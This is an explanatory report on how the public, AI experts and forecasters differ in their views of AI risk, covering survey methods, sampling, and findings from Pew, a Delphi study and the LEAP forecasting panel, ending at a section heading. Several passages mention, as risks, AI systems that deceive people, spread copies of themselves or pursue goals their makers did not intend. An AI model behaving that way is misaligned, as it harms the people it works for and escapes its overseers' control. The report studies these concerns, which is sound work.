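# How public and expert views of AI risk differ, and why it matters

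## What a threat model is and how people are asked for theirs

AI specialists and the public tend to see different dangers in AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a majority rated the risks to society as high. Their most common reason was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or stopping them from thinking for themselves. A few months later, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists to assess 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The risks the specialists judged most severe included "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that can deceive people, help build weapons or spread copies of themselves.

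Some of that contrast comes from differences in the questions. Pew asked people to give a reason in their own words, while Saeri and colleagues had each specialist spread 100 points of probability over five levels of harm. Before comparing the answers, it helps to know what a full answer would contain and which parts of it each question can elicit.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a person's or group's account of what could go wrong, how it could happen, how likely and how bad it is, and who is responsible. The term comes from computer security, where engineers write down who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to defend.

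People don't need technical training to have a threat model. A schoolteacher in her forties gave Pew Research Center a nearly complete one in a few lines. The harm she describes is that children don't develop their own curiosity and problem-solving, and the route to it is that they hand the hard part of learning to a machine. She thinks this is already happening, so she has little need to estimate its likelihood, and she doesn't quantify its severity. She assigns responsibility to the adults who remember a world without AI.

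The specialists' account of dangerous capabilities has the same five parts, but their contents are very different. The harm is on a mass scale and can come from malicious people, a "misaligned" system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend), or plain failure. On average, the panel estimated a roughly one in five chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The specialists place responsibility mainly on governments and the companies that build general-purpose AI models.

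Each part of a threat model involves an implicit choice, such as what counts as harm. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) define a risk as any possible threat to something people value, including livelihoods, markets and democracy. If only deaths and financial losses counted, the teacher would have no threat model.

Severity is harder still. Saeri and colleagues call an outcome "catastrophic" if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the same scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. They concede that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Their bar for catastrophe is much lower than the bar for existential risk, which involves human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects,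 so a reader who confuses the two will badly misread the numbers.

Responsibility can mean that an actor should deal with a risk, is able to deal with it, or helps cause the harm. Saeri and colleagues define all three but collected a single rating that combines them. They also point out that disagreement about who is exposed to a risk is mostly factual, so better evidence could settle it, while disagreement about who should act is mostly about values.

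### Six ways of asking

A closed survey question offers a fixed set of answers. Its great advantage is that pollsters can put identical words to different people, or to the same population year after year. When Pew Research Center (2025) did this with the US public and a group of AI experts, 51% of the public and 15% of the experts called themselves more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Such a question measures how concerned people are, not how likely they think harm is. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites a poll in which 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That conclusion is reasonable, but the poll doesn't show how large they think the risk is. Given what is at stake, someone who puts the chance at 1% may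 be very concerned, even more so than someone who puts it at 10%. Closed lists also leave out any worry their writers didn't think of.

An open question avoids that last problem by letting people write what they like, but then somebody has to sort the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and got 3,718 replies. One team member sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories. The team debated these, settled on 51, and then assigned every reply to up to three. Their headline result is that only 3% named existential risk. But "alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%) are separate categories, and a team that grouped the replies differently could have reported as much as 8%. The question also asked for "one thing", so a researcher who fears both fake news and extinction had to leave one out. Open answers are much better at showing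 what comes to mind first than at showing everything a person believes.

Percentages from open questions can also mislead because they may cover only some respondents. In Pew Research Center's survey, 27% of those who rated the risks as high mentioned eroding abilities and connections, which is about 15% of all adults.

In a probability forecast, people estimate how likely an event is to happen by some date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the most elaborate such effort for AI, which puts monthly questions to 339 experts, with a public sample for comparison. The organisers write rules in advance for what counts as the event happening. Once the date passes, they score the forecasts, and they tie pay to accuracy.

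The scoring has to reward honesty, and the simplest rule that does so is the Brier score. If a forecaster reports probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² when the event happens and *p*² when it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is *q* therefore expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. But this incentive is weak when the event is rare. A person who believes 5% and reports zero expects a penalty of 0.05 instead of 0.0475. A correct forecast of human extinction also can't be rewarded, because no forecaster would be alive to receive the reward.

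Even a well-made forecast doesn't show whether the forecaster is worried about the outcome. The median expert on the panel expected 15% of adults to use AI for companionship or emotional support every day by 2030, but we can't tell from that figure whether the expert dreads this. Questions that organisers can score may also differ from the ones people care about. Murphy and colleagues wanted to know how fast AI would progress, and asked panellists to predict which description of progress the panel itself would choose in 2030. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected that this differs from the chance of rapid progress. The organisers corrected their wording but maintained that their main findings stood.

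O'Donovan and colleagues object more fundamentally that asking AI researchers for probabilities of catastrophe treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They mainly criticize a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the group AI Impacts. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the figures by noting that four differently worded questions about extinction or a similar outcome all gave medians of 5% or 10%. That is decent evidence that the estimates are stable across wordings, but not that AI researchers are good at making them.

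A Delphi study surveys experts in rounds, and between rounds the participants see the group's answers and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. After each of the first two, they sent participants charts of everyone's ratings and the written reasons, with names removed so that nobody would defer to a famous colleague. This clears up disagreements caused only by misunderstanding a definition. The remaining agreement may still be wrong, and unlike the forecasting panel, the study doesn't later check its answers against events.

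The answers also depend on which question the panel is asked. Over-reliance on AI ranked 20th of 24 risks when the specialists rated severity, which they did only for risks they said they knew about. It ranked eighth when all of them picked their top three worries from the whole list.

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, give the participants briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then ask the original questions again. Usually they also survey a control group, since opinions might have changed anyway. Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* include a forum with Meta on generative AI and a poll in Taiwan on using AI to protect the integrity of information. The method gives an idea of what people would think if they had time and information, so it is a poor guide to what they think now. The results depend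 a lot on who wrote the briefing material. A control group can show that the process as a whole changed people's minds, but not which part of it did.

In a citizens' assembly, members of the public hear evidence, deliberate and write recommendations. Organisers choose the members by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and region. A smaller version is often called a citizens' jury. Of the six methods, this is probably the best at bringing out views on responsibility, because members have to decide who should do what. It is the worst at measuring how common a view is, because the group is small and, unlike the rest of the country, has spent days hearing evidence and deliberating. Members are also limited to the question the organisers set.

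### Who gets asked

None of this helps if the respondents don't represent the population. For a probability sample, researchers choose people at random from the population. Pew recruits its standing panel of US adults by mailing invitations to random addresses from a Postal Service file that covers at least 90% of the population, and in each household it asks for the adult with the next birthday. An opt-in panel takes anyone who signs up. To show how misleading opt-in results can be, Roser cites a poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, the figure was 3%.

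Random selection doesn't guarantee a representative sample either. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 study behind the 51% and 15% figures, 91% of the panel members contacted took part. The response rate falls to 3% after accounting for everyone who ignored the original invitation to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew can partly correct for this by using official statistics on the adult population to give more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented.

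Many academic studies of the public use weaker samples. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) recruited 212 members of the public through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and SurveySwap. Most were in Europe, and more than half were millennials. Loakman and Lin criticise Pew for relying on members of a survey panel, but Pew chose its panel at random, while Loakman and Lin's respondents selected themselves, so the criticism applies more strongly to their own study. Their results may be interesting as a description of those 212 people, but they don't measure public opinion in any country.

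### Who counts as an expert

Surveys of experts face a problem earlier, when researchers choose whom to ask. Doctors and lawyers need a licence, so researchers can sample them from a register. AI experts need no licence and have no register, and both Pew Research Center and O'Donovan and colleagues report that they could find no ready list to sample from. Each research team therefore builds its own list, and in doing so decides who counts as an expert.

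| Study | Who counted as an expert | How the researchers found them | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US residents whose work or research relates to AI | Authors and speakers at 21 conferences | 1,013 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, worldwide | Emails to a random 99,516 of them | 4,260 |
| Murphy and colleagues | Computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff, policy researchers | Citations, top conference papers, company and institute staff, referrals | 339 |
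| Saeri and colleagues | People with two years in a relevant role or three research contributions on AI governance and risk | Invitations, colleagues' nominations, a public self-nomination form | 272 |
| Loakman and Lin | Self-described practitioners who rated their own knowledge at 3 out of 5 or higher | Mailing lists, social media, industry contacts | 76 |

An "AI expert" may be a speaker at a finance summit, an engineer at a company that builds the models, an economist who studies jobs, or a policy analyst who has never trained a model. There are good reasons to include each of them. The engineer knows the systems from inside but has a financial stake in them, and the economist may know far more about unemployment than the engineer or the analyst. The mix may not matter much for forecasts of AI progress, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between their four groups,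 but it could matter a good deal for views of risk. People who already worry about AI are more likely to take jobs in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that those who volunteer for a survey on the subject may be more worried than their peers.

Most invited experts never reply. About 13% of the people Pew emailed completed its survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the answers they analysed come from 4.3% of those invited. Nobody knows the makeup of the full population of AI experts, so their answers can't be weighted to match it, as the public's can. Murphy and colleagues adjust their results to match their original list of experts, which corrects for people who declined but not for people missing from the list. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, the Pew researcher Brian Kennedy says that Pew's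 results don't represent all AI experts.

When public and expert views differ, there are four main explanations. One is question wording, meaning that researchers ask the two groups different questions, or ask in ways that make their answers differ. Another is the deficit model, which is the idea that the public worries mainly because it knows too little about the technology. A third is values, since the two groups could agree on every fact and still disagree about which harms matter most. The last is distrust, meaning that people worry less about the technology than about the companies and governments in charge of it.

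## What the public and AI experts say they worry about

The public and AI experts differ mostly about AI's benefits. In surveys that put the same questions to both groups, experts expect far more good from AI than the public does, but the two groups worry about misinformation and bias roughly equally. The big exceptions are jobs and human connection, which the public is much more worried about losing. The fears of specialists who work on AI risk only partly overlap with the public's.

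### Pew's comparison of Americans and AI experts

The most useful comparison comes from two surveys that Pew Research Center published together in April 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. It found the experts at conferences on subjects ranging from technical research to business, policy and ethics, so the group includes people who study AI's effects on society as well as people who build it. Pew left out experts living abroad to make the two groups easier to compare.

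Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* reports that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The rest of the public was divided, with 35% expecting a negative effect, 33% expecting equal good and bad, and 16% unsure. Among the experts, 15% expected a negative effect, so the two groups differed by 39 points on optimism but only 20 on pessimism.

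The public and the experts are even further apart on what AI will do for them personally. Among the experts, 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit them than harm them, compared with 24% of the public. In the public group, 43% expected harm and a third didn't know. But these answers don't show that the two groups disagree about any fact. Both could be right, since someone who makes a living from AI will probably benefit from more of it and a call-centre worker may not.

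Experts were more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on particular parts of life. The public was most hopeful about medical care, where 44% expected a positive effect, compared with 84% of experts. The figures were 21% and 69% for the economy, and 24% and 61% for schools. Three quarters of the experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive, compared with 17% of the public.

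Experts were at least as likely as the public to expect AI to harm elections and news, which suggests that they aren't simply enthusiasts for their own field. On elections, 61% of experts expected a negative effect, compared with 50% of the public, and only 11% expected a positive one, about the same as the public's 9%. On news, 56% of experts and 51% of the public expected a negative effect.

The questions about specific worries show a similar split. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 70% of experts and 66% of the public were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI. The public worried more than the experts about impersonation and the misuse of personal data, though around two thirds of experts were highly concerned about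 impersonation and 60% about data misuse. The large differences were over job losses (56% of the public and 25% of experts were highly concerned) and the loss of connection between people (57% and 37%).

### What they disagree about on jobs

The public and experts disagree less about jobs than those figures suggest. When Pew asked about particular occupations, 73% of each group expected AI to reduce the number of cashiers over 20 years, and about six in ten of each expected fewer journalists. But only 39% of the experts expected fewer jobs overall, compared with 64% of the public. A third of the experts thought AI would make little difference to the total, and 19% expected more jobs.

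The most likely interpretation is that many experts expect new jobs to replace the old ones and most of the public doesn't, though Pew didn't ask about that directly. Machine-learning researchers have no special authority on this question, which belongs to labour economics. The experts don't all agree on it either. In one of the 30 interviews Pew ran alongside the survey, an expert guessed that AI creates perhaps ten jobs for every thousand it takes away. Another was excited about automating code even though writing software was a large part of their job.

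For truck drivers, though, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. This disagreement is probably about what AI can do, since 51% of experts and 19% of the public said that today's AI would drive people around better than human drivers do. The public was more likely than experts to expect job losses among teachers (43% against 31%). All these expert answers date from 2024, and AI has improved so much since then that the same people might well answer differently now.

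### Men and women

Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public. Female experts were about twice as likely as male experts to be more concerned than excited (24% against 11%), and they worried far more about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information. Male and female experts were about equally worried about job losses.

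The high share of men among the experts accounts for only around six points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. Pew's percentages imply that about three quarters of the experts who replied were men, but a sample with equal numbers of men and women would still have been about 50% positive. Female experts were also more positive than men in the general public.

The reason men and women in the field differ so much is less clear. Women in the sample may have been more likely to work on ethics or policy than on building systems, which would partly explain the gap. The published comparisons by employer don't settle the question, but they suggest that type of employer matters less than sex. Among experts in private companies, 63% were positive about AI's effect on the country, compared with 55% of those in universities.

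### AI researchers and the British public

Outside the United States, the closest equivalent is the University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. Besides the open question about people's greatest worry, they gave 4,260 AI researchers lists of possible harms and benefits that Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) had put to the UK public in 2023. The researchers answered in June and July 2024. They worked in 92 countries, with a quarter based in the United States and 11% in the UK, and 81% were men. The comparison is therefore between researchers worldwide and the UK public a year earlier. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between the answers of UK-based researchers and those of other researchers on the main issues.

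Both groups picked the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction. The researchers' choice contrasts with Pew's finding that the public was more worried about human connection, but the two results could both be true, because a harm can rank high on a list without worrying many people.

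The matching top three is decent evidence that ordinary people and researchers have noticed the same problems. But both groups were choosing from a list that somebody else wrote, and they could agree that disinformation is a serious harm while disagreeing widely about how it spreads or who should stop it. The researchers' answers in their own words were also much more scattered. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

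The two groups agreed much less about benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers ticked the statement that AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the UK public did in the ONS survey. Most researchers (87%) thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public.

The 36% figure probably overstates how many British people had rejected AI. Only 28% of the UK public said the risks outweighed the benefits, and anyone who thought AI had no benefits should have said the same, unless they also saw no risks. Some of the 36% may have meant that they couldn't think of a benefit, or that none of the listed ones appealed to them.

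A survey by Bao and colleagues (2025), which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, helps to separate these possibilities. Bao and colleagues asked 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public about both risks and benefits, then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The largest group of scientists (41%) was "ambivalent", meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Scientists were also more often simply positive (21% against 4%) and less often sceptical (10% against 25%). The largest group of the public (46%) was "ambiguous", compared with 29% of scientists.

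If the sceptical group consists of people who see large risks and few benefits, as its name suggests, then about half the scientists and slightly less than half the public saw large risks. On that reading, the two groups differ little in whether they see large risks, but scientists are more likely to see large benefits as well. This may also help explain why the same share of experts and the public, 38%, told Pew they were equally concerned and excited. A scientist with strong feelings in both directions could give that answer, and so could someone who has barely thought about the subject.

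### What risk specialists fear

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues surveyed a different sort of expert: 272 people who work on the harms of AI in research, government, industry and civil society. They came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Participants skipped unfamiliar risks, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The table lists all 24 risks, with wording shortened from the definitions in the study's web summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

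| Area | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and scams |
| People's dealings with AI | Over-reliance; loss of human agency |
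| Society and environment | Centralised power; inequality and worse employment; devalued human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| Failures of AI systems | Goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; harm to AI systems themselves; interactions between AI systems |

The panel judged five of these most severe over the years to 2030: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems), cyberattacks and weapons, centralised power, and false information. Their order means almost nothing, because their average scores all fall between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

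The estimated chances of catastrophe vary more. Assuming companies and governments add no further safeguards, the specialists put the chance at about 21% each for dangerous capabilities and for cyberattacks and weapons, but at 13% for false information. A risk can have a high severity score without much chance of catastrophe. For example, someone who gives level 3 a 60% chance and level 4 a 40% chance gets a severity score of 3.4, even though they give catastrophe no chance. The specialists seem to expect false information to do serious damage fairly reliably, and dangerous capabilities to be more likely to cause a catastrophe.

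"Catastrophe" also needs careful reading here, because a financial loss of more than $100 billion is enough to qualify. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after realising that some of the harms already cost more than that every year. They also acknowledge that a specialist may have had money in mind for one risk and deaths for another. A 21% chance of catastrophe from cyberattacks and weapons could therefore mostly be the chance of an extremely expensive cyberattack, rather than of a million deaths.

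The specialists estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe by 2030. They expected cost-effective safeguards to reduce that number to five: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power. These estimates are averages, and Saeri and colleagues report that the specialists disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, so a minority who gave very high estimates may have raised the averages.

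The panel agreed more readily on who is exposed. On another five-point scale, it rated AI users and other affected members of the public 4 or 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk, but gave affected members of the public only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Companies that build general-purpose models got a 4 or 5 for responsibility across most risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. One participant wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Saeri and colleagues point out that in aviation and medicines, too, passengers and patients bear the harm, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing it. But those industries have binding standards and legal liability, and AI has few equivalents.

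### How the specialists' list compares with the public's

Both the public and experts worry about false information. Experts may worry about it even more than their ranking suggests, because the study splits it into separate risks. When all participants chose their three greatest concerns, 27% picked cyberattacks and weapons, more than any other risk, while 22% picked disinformation and 22% picked the loss of a shared reality. Unless most of the people who picked one of these last two also picked the other, a single category for damage to public information would have ranked first.

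On jobs, the risk specialists look closer to the public than Pew's experts do, since inequality and unemployment is one of the five risks they thought could still end in catastrophe after cost-effective safeguards. *Imagining the Digital Future*, a project at Elon University in North Carolina, asked a representative sample of US adults and an international group of technology experts what AI would do by 2040. These experts were more pessimistic than the public on several of the questions the two groups shared. Some 70% expected AI to make inequalities of wealth worse, compared with 37% of the public, and 79% expected it to be bad for privacy, compared with 66%. But the public was more pessimistic about employment and education, and less hopeful about access to accurate information and about leisure. The experts weren't a scientific sample, so the percentages don't deserve much weight. Still,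 experts can be more or less pessimistic than the public depending on whom the researchers choose.

The public and the specialists differ most clearly over lost abilities. In Pew's June 2025 survey, this was the most common reason people gave for rating AI's risks as high, but the specialists ranked over-reliance near the bottom for severity. The severity scale probably explains a good part of that difference. Saeri and colleagues defined severity through ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy, but none covers learning, skill or friendship. A specialist who shared the schoolteacher's fear that children will stop thinking for themselves would have struggled to rate it as severe. That may be why over-reliance ranked much higher when participants chose their top concerns without the scale.

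Several of the other risks specialists name are causes of harm more than harms people would feel directly. Few people would tell a pollster they worry about "competitive dynamics", but many think AI is moving too fast, which may be the same worry in everyday words.

### American opinion in 2026

Roser collected five US surveys from 2026, each with a probability sample of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive, though the margin depended on the question. In March, Quinnipiac University found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm. In October, Ipsos asked how good or bad AI was for society, and 17% answered "extremely bad" while 2% answered "extremely good".

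Pew's question about concern and excitement has the longest record of the five. In June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT was becoming widely known, and the national figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes Americans as increasingly worried over the years, which fits the change since 2021 but not the steady figures since 2023.

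Overall concern stayed flat, but it changed within age groups. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. Nationally, the share of adults who expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, and the increase was largest among those under 30.

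Many people use AI despite these worries. In February 2026, 49% of the 5,119 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) said they used chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. Three in ten adults, or roughly six in ten chatbot users, said chatbots helped their productivity. Only 5% of adults said chatbots hurt their productivity, and 7% said they hurt their relationships. Yet 40% of adults expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. Many people seem to worry more about what AI will do to other people or society as a whole than about what it is doing to them. Personal information is an exception, as 71% thought AI would make theirs less secure.

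Many people now also worry about keeping AI under control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. In that poll, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and as many said the same about protecting workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll from the same month in which most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

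Concern about "human control" may be close to what risk specialists call misalignment, but it could also mean wanting a doctor to make the final diagnosis or a manager, rather than a program, to decide whom to fire. The poll results don't show which meaning respondents had in mind. They do suggest that the public shares some of the experts' worries about runaway machines, in addition to worrying about jobs and fake videos, especially since a majority of Americans say they are concerned about AI threatening human survival.

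### Other countries

In 2025, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, a larger share than in many of the 24 other countries compared in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Findings about "the public" that rest on American polls may therefore exaggerate how worried people are elsewhere. They may also exaggerate the gap between the public and experts, but this is hard to check because few researchers outside the United States and Britain have asked both groups the same questions, though one German study has.

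### Agreement and disagreement by harm

In the table, "concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

| Harm | Public | AI experts | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information | 66% concerned | 70% concerned | Close | McClain and colleagues |
| Biased decisions | 55% concerned | 55% concerned | Same | McClain and colleagues |
| Damage to elections | 50% expect it | 61% expect it | Experts gloomier | Pew Research Center |
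| Cybercrime | In top three (UK) | In top three (worldwide) | Close | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Misuse of personal data | Higher than experts | 60% concerned | Public more worried | McClain and colleagues |
| Job losses | 56% concerned | 25% concerned | Public far more worried | McClain and colleagues |
| Loss of human connection | 57% concerned | 37% concerned | Public more worried | McClain and colleagues |
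| Wealth inequality | 37% expect it to worsen | 70% expect it to worsen | Experts far gloomier, but not a scientific sample | Imagining the Digital Future |
| Lost abilities and over-reliance | Most common reason for rating risks high | 20th of 24 for severity, eighth among top concerns | Public more worried, on very different questions | Pew's June 2025 survey; Saeri and colleagues |
| AI acting dangerously on its own | Most are worried | "Dangerous capabilities" among the five most severe risks | Both worried, but no shared question | CBS News; Saeri and colleagues |

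## How the public, experts and superforecasters forecast AI harm

Pew found that the American public is far more concerned about AI than experts are. But when researchers ask for the probability of a disaster, experts give higher figures than the public does. In May and June 2026, the median expert on one forecasting panel gave a 62% chance that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050, while the median member of the public gave 35%. Superforecasters, who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, gave the highest figure, 70%.

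These numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy and colleagues run. LEAP is a good way to compare the three groups because they all answer the same questions.

### Who is on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Twenty of its experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. About 28% of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks, compared with 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave these people less weight to match the invited group, the results of the first three surveys barely changed. But those surveys were mostly about AI's progress and use, so the check is weaker evidence about forecasts of harm.

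Most of the 60 superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

The public group has about 1,400 members and is not fully typical of the public. Its members are mostly people who had already worked on the institute's earlier projects through an online platform and had stuck with demanding tasks over several weeks. The institute later recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, then weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. Weighting can correct an imbalance in those six traits, but not in how much people enjoy forecasting. People who will spend half an hour on forecasts for $8 may also think about AI differently from people who wouldn't.

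Each survey has five or six questions, with background information and past figures. For questions about quantities, forecasters usually give three numbers: a middle estimate, a low one they think has a 25% chance of being too high, and a high one they think has a 25% chance of being too low. They also explain their reasoning in writing, and the institute awards prizes for good explanations. In the first three surveys, the median time spent on each survey was 29 minutes for the public, 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters.

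Carelessness probably isn't the main reason the public's forecasts differ from the experts', although the difference in time might suggest it is. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had been accurate in other studies with those who had been inaccurate, and found that neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other.

### How much progress each group expects

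In the first three surveys, or waves, the public mostly expected slower AI progress and adoption than experts did. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the results, reports that the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more progress in 21%. In the remaining cases, the two groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable.

Self-driving cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. The median expert expected that share to reach 20% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 12%. Experts expected people to use generative AI during 18% of US working hours in 2030, and the public expected 10%. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, experts expected the best AI to score 75% by 2030, and the public expected 50%.

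These are differences between medians, and the groups' forecasts overlap a lot. Murphy and colleagues' figures imply that a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups' forecasts didn't differ. The public and experts also gave much the same forecasts for AI's electricity use.

The public's forecasts have since moved further from those of experts and superforecasters. In wave 1 and again nine months later, in April and May 2026, forecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), 8 is one of the century (such as electricity), and 9 is one of the millennium (such as agriculture). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the superforecasters' average rose from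 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average hardly changed, going from 7.18 to 7.25.

### How likely each group thinks serious harm is

The questions about harm came in wave 9. The 62%, 70% and 35% figures are for a single AI-driven event that passes either threshold. One airliner crash could pass the threshold for deaths. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

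The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI directly causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years. Today that would be over 800 million people. Forecasters answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The table shows the median expert's forecasts.

| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
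| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100. The 2030 forecast rises more than twelvefold, though from a tiny base. In the rapid scenario, the median expert forecast a 15% chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100, so experts saw AI as the source of most of the danger. The institute's summary gives these forecasts only for experts, so experts and the public can be compared directly only on the smaller disaster.

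Experts also expected rapid AI progress to worsen more familiar harms. They forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. With rapid progress, they saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

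### The trouble with the scenario question

It would be useful to combine the slow and rapid forecasts into one overall risk by multiplying the risk in each scenario by the chance of that scenario and adding the results. LEAP seemed to supply those chances in wave 1, when Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave slow progress 28%, rapid progress 23%, and a moderate scenario the rest.

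But in wave 1, forecasters were asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate but expects panellists to disagree. She might answer 20% slow, 60% moderate and 20% rapid, even though she thinks rapid progress has no chance.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) raised the problem of confusing the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario with the probability of that scenario. A comment on the announcement compared this to confusing a candidate's predicted share of the vote with the candidate's chance of winning. In the corrected version of *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the rapid scenario fits best.

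The mistake doesn't undermine the forecasts of catastrophe, because for those people were asked to assume a scenario rather than to say how likely it was. But 28% and 23% shouldn't be used to calculate an overall risk. On a later question that avoided the problem, the median expert gave an 80% probability that more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists before 2100. The institute defines artificial general intelligence roughly as AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

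Critics also thought that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. In that scenario, some homes have robots that can load a dishwasher by 2030, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites a Wall Street forecast that a general-purpose household robot would take until about 2035. Forecasters who expect less progress than the slow scenario have no option that matches their view.

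### Why a worried public might expect fewer disasters

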